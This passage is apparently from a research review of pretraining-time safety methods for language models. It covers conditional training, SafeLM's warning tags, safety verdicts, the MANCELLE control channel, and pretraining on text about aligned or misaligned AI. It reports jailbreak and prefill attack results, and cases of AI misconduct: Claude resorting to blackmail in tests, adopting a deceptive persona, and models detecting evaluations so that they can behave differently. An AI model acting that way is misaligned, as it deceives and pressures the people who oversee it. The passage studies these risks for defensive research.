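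- Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others.
- Unlikelihood training predicts the good segments as usual but lowers the probability of each token in the bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the importance of each segment by exp(R/β), where R is its score and β sets how strongly the score counts.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same with the difference between the score and the score the model expected.
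- Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a marker in front of each segment, "good" if its score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't.

Conditional training minimises this loss:

L = −ln p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is a segment of the document and cᵢ is its marker. Training is ordinary next-token prediction on text that contains markers, so the model learns what kind of segment follows each marker. To generate text, the developer puts a "good" marker at the start and samples from p(x | c₁ = good).

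As an invented example, suppose one in ten sentences after some opening is an insult, and the scorer catches 90 per cent of the insults without mislabelling anything harmless. A standard model would follow that opening with an insult 10 per cent of the time. Among the sentences marked "good", the share of insults is 0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 1.1 per cent, so a model that has learned the markers perfectly would write an insult about 1 per cent of the time when generating text marked "good". Using the same scorer to filter out sentences would leave the same share of insults in the corpus, but a model trained on that corpus would never see the insults that were removed.

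When the models wrote without a prompt, their average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so these scores may overstate the improvement. Filtering also worked well and did best on code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. The two regression methods barely reduced unwanted output.

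Korbak and colleagues then had another language model write prompts intended to provoke bad output, building on the most successful ones for ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training did up to ten times better than standard training. The output still got worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

Conditional training slightly improved accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly matched standard training on language-comprehension tasks after fine-tuning, but it made the models worse at writing working code. The models also became less similar to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model whose output was used to measure general ability. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), conjectures that models trained with markers score worse on this measure because GPT-3's text contains no markers and so differs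 from their training data.

Conditional training also reduced the variety of words across 2,048 samples, although the team saw no collapse. Some loss is to be expected, because a model prompted with the "good" label draws on only part of what it learned. A scorer that confuses profanity with hostility would leave much good fiction out of that part.

These models were too small to support strong conclusions. A reader of the team's LessWrong post, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, asked whether the results would change with billions of parameters, and the team replied that they weren't sure.

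### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined a label with several kinds of rewritten text. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters.

The team first scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. One scorer was a small classifier trained on examples that a version of GPT-4 had labelled, and the other was a larger model that followed written instructions. Each page got the higher of the two scores, because the team preferred false alarms to misses. In one false alarm, Llama 3.1 8B, a model the team tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

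The team then treated the text in four ways:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts, conversations and other formats that explain the sensitive content. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.
- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why.
- The same dialogues became articles of moral education, so that the lesson would not appear only in conversations.
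- In passages that the scorers judged unsafe, the team inserted a warning tag at random positions amounting to 5 per cent of the passage's length.

The tag is useful because a program can check how likely the model is to write it next. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations, extends each by one token and retains the most probable. SafeBeam modifies this by first discarding the half of the candidates in which the warning tag is most likely to come next. It then keeps the most probable of the rest. If the model gives the tag a probability of 0.3 after one candidate and 0.01 after another, SafeBeam tends to drop the first, even if it reads more naturally.

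Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Before any post-training, it was 44 per cent with standard pretraining and 11 per cent with safety pretraining. Ordinary safety training then brought the rate close to zero for every model. The difference returned when the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to safety. The table gives the rate after that fine-tuning, as the team added one kind of text after another.

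| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning tags | 8.4% | not given |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen harmful text hasn't learned how to respond to it, which is close to what the 4chan experiment suggests. They describe moral education as the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 11.6 for the tags. These figures might have been different if the team had added the components in a different order. The tags had this effect only when they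 were in the pretraining text. When the team introduced them only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30 per cent.

The benchmark averages hardly moved, but several of the tests were too hard for these models to reveal much damage. Every version scored between 27 and 29 per cent on MMLU, barely above guessing. The model with moral education scored lower than the unfiltered model on maths problems (4.7 against 7.0 per cent) and on a trivia test (33.3 against 35.2 per cent). The paper gives no breakdown for the model with tags. It is also inconsistent about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The results section reports no worsening on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but the introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal. Neither the benchmarks nor the refusal test measures the variety of the models' output, which a search for the most probable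 safe continuation could easily reduce.

### A verdict every hundred words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that cleaning the text can't be enough, because models can learn harmful behaviour from safe text. They tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. There, "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. The reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful, since it tells a poisoner what to use.

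The team removed all the harmful reversals from the training text of a model with 135 million parameters, then trained it to refuse harmful requests. The model refused direct requests, but when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, 30.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, rising to 43.2 per cent after harmless fine-tuning. The model had evidently learned to reverse facts, perhaps from the harmless drugs, since the text stated facts about those in both directions. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings led to higher success rates (43.0 and 62.0 per cent). Removing every mention of a harmful effect stopped almost all the attacks from succeeding, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

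The inference needed here is very simple, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model could reconstruct a laboratory method. But it shows that a filter can remove every harmful sentence and still leave enough information for a model to produce new ones.

Li and colleagues propose adding safety verdicts to the text. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and use a small classifier to judge each one. After a harmless segment, they insert a short note containing the word "Safe". After a harmful one, the note contains the word "Unsafe" and the kind of harm, followed by an end-of-text marker. In the post-training examples, each answer starts with a verdict on the user's request in the same format. The finished model therefore generates verdicts on its own text as it writes, and should stop after an "Unsafe" verdict.

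These verdicts always refer to the segment just before them, whereas SafeLM's tags appear at random positions and may come before the harmful words they refer to. The verdicts also work with standard ways of generating text, while Li and colleagues report that SafeLM's tags are much less effective without SafeBeam.

In the artificial world, the verdicts cut the success of the two attacks to 7.6 and 2.2 per cent, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0 per cent. The team then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text and compared it with SafeLM and with a standard model given safety training. All three refused almost every direct request. The model with verdicts was the most resistant when attackers supplied the beginning of an answer, such as "Sure, here is", and when a program searched for a string of characters to break the refusal. Li and colleagues report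 that the method preserved general ability. The comparison with SafeLM is rough because the two models had different training text before and after pretraining.

A stricter comparison is with a model that learned to write verdicts only in post-training. Pretraining with verdicts raised the share of unsafe answers that the model recognised from 80.4 to 91.2 per cent, but lowered the share of its "Unsafe" verdicts that were correct from 97.8 to 94.9 per cent. An "Unsafe" verdict is supposed to end the answer, so users lose the rest of it when the verdict is wrong.

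The advantage in resisting attacks held for models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, larger models learned to classify text better from post-training alone, so labelling a whole pretraining corpus may be less worthwhile as models grow. The team suggests that labelling only a later part of the corpus might be enough.

### A control channel that the text can't alter

Markers, tags and verdicts all share one input with everything else the model reads, which gives whoever writes the prompt some influence over them. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate the problem with a corpus made up of Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer from the text so far, x₍ₜ₎, which of the two it is reading, and its prediction of the next token is a weighted average:

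p(next token | x₍ₜ₎) = Σ p(next token | x₍ₜ₎, f) · p(f | x₍ₜ₎)

The sum runs over the two possible sources f. As an invented example, suppose the model is 95 per cent confident that it is reading Wikipedia, and "lol" has a probability of 0.0001 there and 0.02 on Reddit. The model gives "lol" a probability of about 0.001. After a few chatty sentences, with no instruction to change style, the model's confidence that it is reading Wikipedia falls to 20 per cent, and the probability of "lol" rises to 0.016, nearly 15 times as much. The same drift can affect an assistant whose earlier messages start to resemble those of a less careful speaker.

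If the developer supplies f separately, the second factor drops out. With f set to Wikipedia, the probability of "lol" in this example stays at 0.0001, no matter how chatty the prompt is. The text can still influence the prediction through the first factor, so the developer never has full control over it.

Castillo and colleagues built this separation into two models called MANCELLE, with 3 billion and 400 million parameters. Each has an encoder, which reads a list of features that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have, and a decoder, which writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every layer, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder.

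The features come from a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3 4B. The team began with 65,536 features, dropped three-quarters of them as unclear, too rare or too common, and merged the remaining features with similar meanings into groups. For the larger model, they then selected the groups that best covered the corpus, which left 844 controls. The smaller model, which they had trained before adding this selection step, has 2,074.

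During pretraining, the encoder received a random number of each segment's most active features and some features absent from it. The team also cut the text at 15 per cent of segment boundaries and joined the pieces to unrelated ones. The text before a join helps little in predicting what comes next, so the model has to rely on the encoder. The model also learned to predict the next segment's features, which lets it fill in the control channel when nobody is using it.

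A developer steers the finished model by giving it examples of the wanted topic or a one-sentence description. The team tested this with 100 topics, such as connections in electrical circuits. The model had to work each topic into answers to unrelated questions. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the topic, addressed the question and read fluently.

The comparison models were Pythia 2.8B, which the team fine-tuned on mostly the same conversations as MANCELLE, and two stronger models, Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B, which had trained on more than 20 times as much text. In the table below, an instruction in the prompt controls these models. Pythia had extra training in following such instructions.

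The attacks tried to remove the topic from the answers. In the first, a language model wrote and refined a sentence to add to the prompt. In the second, the attacker used access to the model's internals to calculate four artificial tokens that don't correspond to real words.

| Model | Topic score | Fluency | Topic kept after added sentence | Topic kept after artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
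| MANCELLE, 3 billion parameters | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 81% |
| Pythia 2.8B with extra training | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 45% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% | 34% |

MANCELLE kept the largest share of its topic score under both attacks. But Pythia started higher, and it still scored 1.41 to MANCELLE's 1.23 after the first attack, which used ordinary hostile prompts. Suitable post-training can therefore provide much of the resistance to such prompts without a special channel. The second attack, which used artificial tokens, cut Pythia's score to 0.56, while MANCELLE's was still 1.06. These scores measure only whether answers stayed on topic. Resisting an attacker who wants an answer about circuits to stop mentioning circuits is different from resisting one who wants instructions for a crime.

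Steering through the channel did little harm to the writing. A combined score for fluency and attention to the question fell from 1.33 with no steering to 1.19 with the strongest. The loss in ability was greater, with the larger MANCELLE scoring 35.0 per cent on MMLU against Pythia's 38.6, and 0.317 against 0.338 on a combined score over six tests, adjusted for guessing. The team attributes the gap to repeating its training text nearly ten times.

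That explanation doesn't fit the smaller model. Castillo and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model of almost the same size, trained on the same documents by the same recipe. The small MANCELLE had a combined score of 0.154, against 0.221 for the ordinary model, and solved 1.2 per cent of a set of programming problems, against 10.4 per cent. MANCELLE's MMLU score of 20.8 per cent was below chance, so part of the problem may be how it answers rather than what it knows. Still, this is the best-controlled measurement of the loss in performance, and it shows a large one.

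Labelling also takes a lot of computation. It used 5 to 10 per cent of the larger model's computing budget, and the share was this low because the model read each labelled text many times. The team estimates that if the model read each text only once, labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

### Knowledge, values and attackers with access

All these methods let a model learn more of the original material than a filter would, which is their main attraction for a historian or a vaccine researcher. Rewriting preserves the least. One page in Maini and colleagues' collection showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and Llama turned it into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The excerpt in the paper no longer mentions the city or the year. Markers and verdicts preserve such facts, but they also preserve dangerous information,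 such as a recipe for nerve gas. Anyone who downloads a model trained with "good" and "bad" markers can start a text with "bad" and generate the kind of text the developer wanted to avoid. Labels, like steering, are therefore better suited to offensive style than to dangerous information.

The methods also differ in how much a developer must decide before training starts. Korbak and colleagues' markers build one scorer and one threshold into the model, so a developer who later found the threshold too strict would have to relabel the corpus and train again. Li and colleagues' verdicts depend on another developer's list of harms. SafeLM requires the most decisions in advance, because its refusals and moral lessons contain reasons as well as judgements.

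Castillo and colleagues designed MANCELLE to postpone such decisions, since its controls describe the content of text without rating it as good or bad. They still had to choose the controls in advance. A language model decided which features were clear enough to keep, and the team agreed with about 80 per cent of the 150 decisions it checked. If no combination of the 844 controls describes some form of manipulation, a developer can't steer against it without retraining. Because the controls are neutral, an operator could also use them to request manipulation.

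Attackers with access to a model's parameters remain the hardest to defend against. Li and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM and their own model on harmful answers. SafeLM's attack success rate rose above 75 per cent, and was still above 60 per cent with SafeBeam. Their own model's rate stayed at 7 per cent, but this relied on two measures available to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model without handing it over. The company adds about 30 of its own training examples to the customer's data and forces every answer to begin with a verdict. Without these measures, which nobody can impose on the user of a downloaded model, the rate was 79.5 per cent, and even harmless fine-tuning raised it from zero to 20.8 per cent.

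MANCELLE's separation also depends on where in the model the attacker can intervene. Each token has extra vectors that feed directly into 14 of the model's layers. When the attacker could set these vectors freely, the topic score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. Subtracting a topic's direction from the model's internal activity lowered the topic score by up to 39 per cent while the answers stayed reasonably fluent, about the same reduction as in the comparison models. Castillo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, the attack that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted best.

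## Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

A model trained on many novels about murderous computers, or essays warning that AI systems may deceive their developers, may predict that an AI would lie or resist being switched off. When the model has to write as an AI, it may then produce that behaviour. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers intend. Unlike abusive posts or weapons papers, these texts mostly can't do harm by themselves.

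Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that training on text about misaligned AI might make models misaligned. He has since called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. Models can turn descriptions into behaviour. The article describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German.

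Two cases in commercial models also suggest that text about AI may change behavior. Anthropic reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because the training data included transcripts of that research. Claude had also resorted to blackmail in tests, which Anthropic's researchers blamed on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). Both cases are weak evidence because neither includes a comparison with the same model trained without the text.

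### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate a wide range of personas during pretraining, because predicting a novel or a forum argument well requires representing what the people in it want and believe. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose replies the user sees. On this account, because the Assistant is an AI, the model draws on the AIs in its training text when simulating it, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

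In the strictest version of this idea, each post-training example is evidence about which persona is speaking:

p(persona | example) ∝ p(example | persona) · p(persona)

As an invented example, suppose a model gives a probability of 98 per cent to the Assistant being a careful adviser and 2 per cent to its being a malicious one. The careful adviser would write a certain piece of dangerous medical advice 1 per cent of the time, and the malicious one 80 per cent. After training on that advice, the probability of the malicious persona is

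(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 62%

Stories about AI may affect a model's behaviour by changing how likely it is to adopt each persona before post-training starts. Post-training then makes the personas that fit its examples more likely. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. A malicious persona is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code unprompted, so training on that code makes the malicious persona more likely. If the user has asked for insecure code, both personas would write it about equally often, so the probabilities should hardly change. Researchers do find that explicitly requesting the insecure code prevents most of the wider misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this account somewhat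 too strong, but find the general picture useful.

They also cite evidence from inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, where a feature that becomes more active with emergent misalignment also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

Behaviour unlike that of any person or character would be evidence against the theory. Models make strange mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but Marks and colleagues attribute these to limited ability, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might give a character the wrong figure. The explanation is reasonable, but if it is used to explain every odd behaviour, no observation could refute the theory. A stronger counterexample would be a model that consistently pursued a goal that none of its personas had. For instance, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between personas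 until one held the user's attention.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues is some evidence against the strict version of the theory, in which post-training only refines the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. If post-training only refined the Assistant, the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect what the user says. The theory could also become less accurate as post-training grows, since networks trained purely by reinforcement learning can pursue goals in chess without any human examples. However, Marks and colleagues did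 not notice its predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training expanded considerably.

### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Much of the early evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment came from fine-tuning existing models on a set of documents. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Turner's post, one participant wanted to know whether the effect would remain strong if the text was scattered through a pretraining corpus. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. There were four main conditions:

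- The unfiltered model had ordinary data. Its pretraining checkpoint came from *Deep Ignorance*.
- The filtered model had almost no text about AI. A blocklist removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining text, and the team filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- A third model had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents in which AIs misbehave.
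- A fourth had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents in which AIs behave well.

To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Of these, 2,671 came from essays, blogs and podcasts, and 1,503 from a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

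Other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question from the articles, nearly 15 million in all. The documents took the form of research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each shows an AI in a similar situation choosing one action and explains why it avoided the other. The models wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

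All the models then got the same post-training, consisting of about 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO. The last column gives their scores when the prompt described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
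| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Filtering also helped, which is the most direct evidence that ordinary web text about AI makes these answers worse. But random guessing gives 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent is little evidence that it leans towards misbehaviour. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position, which pushes the score towards 50 per cent because the team presented the options in both orders. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning what the questions are about.

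The results for misaligned documents fit the hypothesis less well. Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that descriptions of malign AI produce a more malign assistant, but the model trained on these documents throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered model. This resembles the 4chan result, in which bad examples made bad behaviour easier to correct. The finished assistant was worse than the unfiltered one, at about 42 per cent, only when the team saved the misaligned documents for the last part of base training.

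Fine-tuning the finished models on another 730 million tokens of harmless code and multiple-choice questions hardly changed their scores. But all four main models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. None of the four kinds of pretraining gave consistent protection.

### Loss of general ability

After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49 per cent on seven benchmarks, the filtered model 48 per cent and the model with aligned documents 45 per cent. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal, but it varied between benchmarks. Adding the aligned documents lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 85 to 74 per cent. The score on PIQA, where guessing gives 50 per cent, fell from 66 to 55 per cent.

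These losses may be partly chance. When the team added the same documents to the filtered data, scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA barely dropped, but the score on school maths problems fell to 24 per cent, compared with 35 for the unfiltered model. The team could afford only one pretraining run per condition, at about $35,000 each, so it couldn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs.

### Choosing the right answer and acting on it

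The test may measure whether a model knows which answer developers want. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions are valid, but it also shows that the expected answer is easy to recognise. In many of their sample questions, the misaligned option includes a self-serving excuse, while the aligned one accepts a worse outcome for the AI. A model trained on thousands of documents about each situation could learn that pattern and still behave badly in a long task without listed options.

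The textbook questions only partly deal with this problem, because the same model wrote them in the same format. A model can also score well without the extra documents. With the same prompt, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model trained on aligned documents. OLMo 2 had far more training and different post-training, so the extra documents may add less to a better-trained model.

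Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for tests that require using tools or working through long tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of their documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The aligned documents still improved answers to the multiple-choice questions. In more realistic conversations, they usually did no better than the misaligned ones, and in tasks the model carried out by itself, neither kind made a significant difference on average. This is the best available evidence on whether a model's multiple-choice answers predict its actions, and it is discouraging. However, OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens of each kind and added them after pretraining, so using more documents or adding them earlier might have a larger effect.

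The documents might also make a model better at detecting tests, a possibility OpenAI did not rule out. Transformer reports that Redwood Research, an AI security non-profit, found that Claude Sonnet 4 inferred it was being tested less than 10 per cent of the time in some evaluations. Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, probably because it had encountered misalignment evaluations in training. A model that detects a test can give the approved answer and behave differently elsewhere.

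Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail but didn't improve the results of a separate alignment assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs did improve alignment, although these texts looked nothing like the tests. Anthropic reports that this improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

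### Removing text about AI or adding more

The filtered model's training data excluded much more than stories about evil robots. The blocklist removed any document that named OpenAI or Anthropic, or that contained a general term such as "transformer". It also removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". One of the documents removed was a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. Tice and colleagues made the list this broad to test the hypothesis and don't recommend it for commercial models.

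A model trained on filtered data would be a poor assistant for a legislator drafting an AI law or a researcher looking for flaws in a safety plan. It might also be worse at monitoring other AI systems, since it may not recognise AI deception if it has never read about it. Nobody has measured these losses. The seven benchmarks barely cover AI, so the one-point fall in their average doesn't show that the model can still reason about AI risk. One hint of the problem is that the filtered model chose more manipulative and callous answers to personality questions than the unfiltered model did. The team suspects that it was close to guessing because it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

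Filtering might not remove the danger either. A science-fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article argued that real AIs, like fictional ones, misbehave because avoiding shutdown and gaining power help with almost any goal. If so, a capable system could behave this way without reading about it. Asking critics to write less would do even less good. In the LessWrong discussion of Turner's post, one commenter doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of tokens. Another worry in that discussion was that people would use the hypothesis to dismiss anyone who warns about AI.

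The argument for filtering only security details is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer that an AI trained without descriptions of security measures would have to work out how to evade them itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposes it. Tice and colleagues also see a case for removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Such a filter could leave novels, news and most criticism of AI in place.

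In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents about aligned AI worked better than filtering text out. Adding documents also keeps critics' writing in the training data, so a model can still learn from it. The added documents often describe an AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it. When the training data included them, filtering made little further difference after post-training. The team paid about $500 to generate roughly a billion tokens with commercial models. At that rate, the full set would cost less than $3,000, a small part of the cost of a training run.

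The kind of text matters, though researchers don't yet know why. Tice and colleagues found that general fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. They suspect that too much of each story was about plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply its lesson to other situations. Anthropic succeeded with stories in a much more capable model, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

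Adding millions of documents about trustworthy AIs might teach a model that AIs generally are trustworthy, which would make it a complacent adviser on AI risk. It might also make the model's fiction about machines more uniform. The aligned documents had little effect on broad personality traits such as openness and extraversion, but the team did not test the model's judgement about other AI systems or the variety of its stories.

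## At what stage of training should safety material appear?

A developer can introduce refusal dialogues, moral commentary or documents about well-behaved AIs at the first step of pretraining, near its end or afterwards. An early start gives the material more time to influence what the model learns from other text. A late start takes less compute to test, because the developer can try several versions on one checkpoint. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests from material introduced late, while its choices in moral dilemmas may depend on an earlier start. Results differ on how well the effects of late material last through later training.

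### Starting at 0, 20 or 60 per cent

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the point at which models began training on safety material from SafeLM: rewritten pages, refusal dialogues, moral education and warning tags. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One got the material from the start, one after 20 per cent of the tokens and one after 60 per cent. Until then, the two delayed models trained only on text that a scorer had rated safe, and a fourth model did so throughout. The delayed models therefore differ from most existing checkpoints, which spent their early training on unfiltered web pages.

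The team measured each model's attack success rate, or how often it complied with harmful requests, using two ways of generating text. Ordinary sampling picked each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam, SafeLM's own method, dropped continuations that were likely to lead to a warning tag. The table gives the starting points with the lowest rates.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
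|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning with safety examples | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Search for a string of characters that breaks refusals | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The timing of safety material made the most difference after the models were fine-tuned on maths. Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier is generally better, but their results fully support this only for SafeBeam on plain requests. With ordinary sampling, the models did best when they were trained on safe text for a while before the safety material was introduced.

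Sam and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned language well can absorb safety lessons more deeply, while one that sees them from the start may learn shallow rules. SafeBeam depends on the model predicting when the warning tag will appear, so it may benefit from more training with the tag. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity supports the second explanation, because it separated safe pages from unsafe ones most accurately in the model that had seen tags from the start. Neither explanation accounts for the last row of the table, where SafeBeam did better with a delayed start.

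The experiment also varied the quantity of safety material along with its timing. The model that received safety material from the start trained on the mixture containing it for all 600 billion tokens, while the model that first received it 60 per cent of the way through training did so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that models with more safety material weren't consistently safer. This is a good answer for ordinary sampling, where the delayed models did better with less, but a weak one for SafeBeam on plain requests, where the model with the most material did best and quantity alone could explain the result.

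The timing had little effect on usefulness. Sam and colleagues report no meaningful loss on standard benchmarks, and earlier starts seemed to help slightly on average. Models with earlier starts refused harmless requests slightly less often under ordinary sampling. Under SafeBeam they refused these requests slightly more often, but more of the answers they did give were helpful.

### A persona from the first token

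SafeLM's material teaches a model what to refuse, but most of it doesn't show the assistant expressing values of its own. According to the persona selection account, post-training forms the assistant from characters the model learned in pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, worry that this makes the assistant a mix of whatever voices the corpus contained, so they add the intended voice to the corpus.

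The team wrote a constitution, a set of numbered articles stating principles for the assistant. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, read web documents up to a random point and write a short first-person reflection, citing articles where relevant. In an invented example, a forum post on secretly tracking a partner's phone might be interrupted by a remark that this takes away the partner's privacy, followed by an article number. A special marker for the assistant precedes each reflection. The model being trained learns to predict the document and the reflection, but not the marker.

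The team added reflections to 51.4 million documents, about 10 per cent of a 500-billion-token corpus drawn from the same collection as Olmo 3's. Half of the annotated text came from documents that SafeLM's classifier scored as harmful and half from a random sample of the others, so that the persona wouldn't appear only beside harmful text. The reflections average 53 tokens and add about 0.55 per cent to the training text. Writing them would take roughly 11,000 GPU-hours at the throughput the team measured.

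This approach can tolerate a poor classifier. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had put in the most harmful category. It gave the same rating to 2.7 per cent and rated 61 per cent benign. Many of the false alarms were spam, source code or safety data sheets. A filter with that error rate would discard a lot of useful text, but here a false alarm only adds a short comment to a harmless page.

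Minder and colleagues compared five models, which for simplicity can be called ordinary, filtered, early, late and combined:

- The ordinary model had no reflections.
- The filtered model had none either, and did not learn to predict the documents scored as harmful.
- The early model saw the reflections throughout pretraining.
- The late model saw them only in midtraining. It reread the annotated documents there but learned only from the reflections, so it learned from exactly the same tokens as the early model.
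- The combined model saw them at both stages, and so saw each one twice.

All five models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations. The model that had written the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers, in the same persona. Minder and colleagues call the purpose of this stage persona binding, because it ties the character from pretraining to the assistant that users talk to. The ordinary model was trained on the same conversations, so the conversations alone can't explain the differences between the models.

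### Risky choices and jailbreaks

The team tested values with questions about the constitution and with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of two-choice dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug were faked. It can report the fraud, or hide it so that patients keep the drug. Hiding it counts as the risky option because it involves deception. The team ran the comparison at two scales.

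| Early model's advantage, in percentage points | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky options, against the late model | About 4 | About 19 |
| Avoiding risky options, against the ordinary model | About 2 | About 18 |
| Hard questions on the constitution, against the late model | About 7 | About 14 |

At the larger scale, the late model avoided risky options no better than the ordinary model did, and filtering didn't help either. The advantage of an early start grew with scale, which is encouraging for a method that has to work in much larger models, but this trend is based on only two scales. The larger run had nearly twice the parameters and five times the text, or about nine times the computation, so either could have caused the growth. On the full set of constitution questions, which includes easier ones, the early model's lead was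 about the same at both scales.

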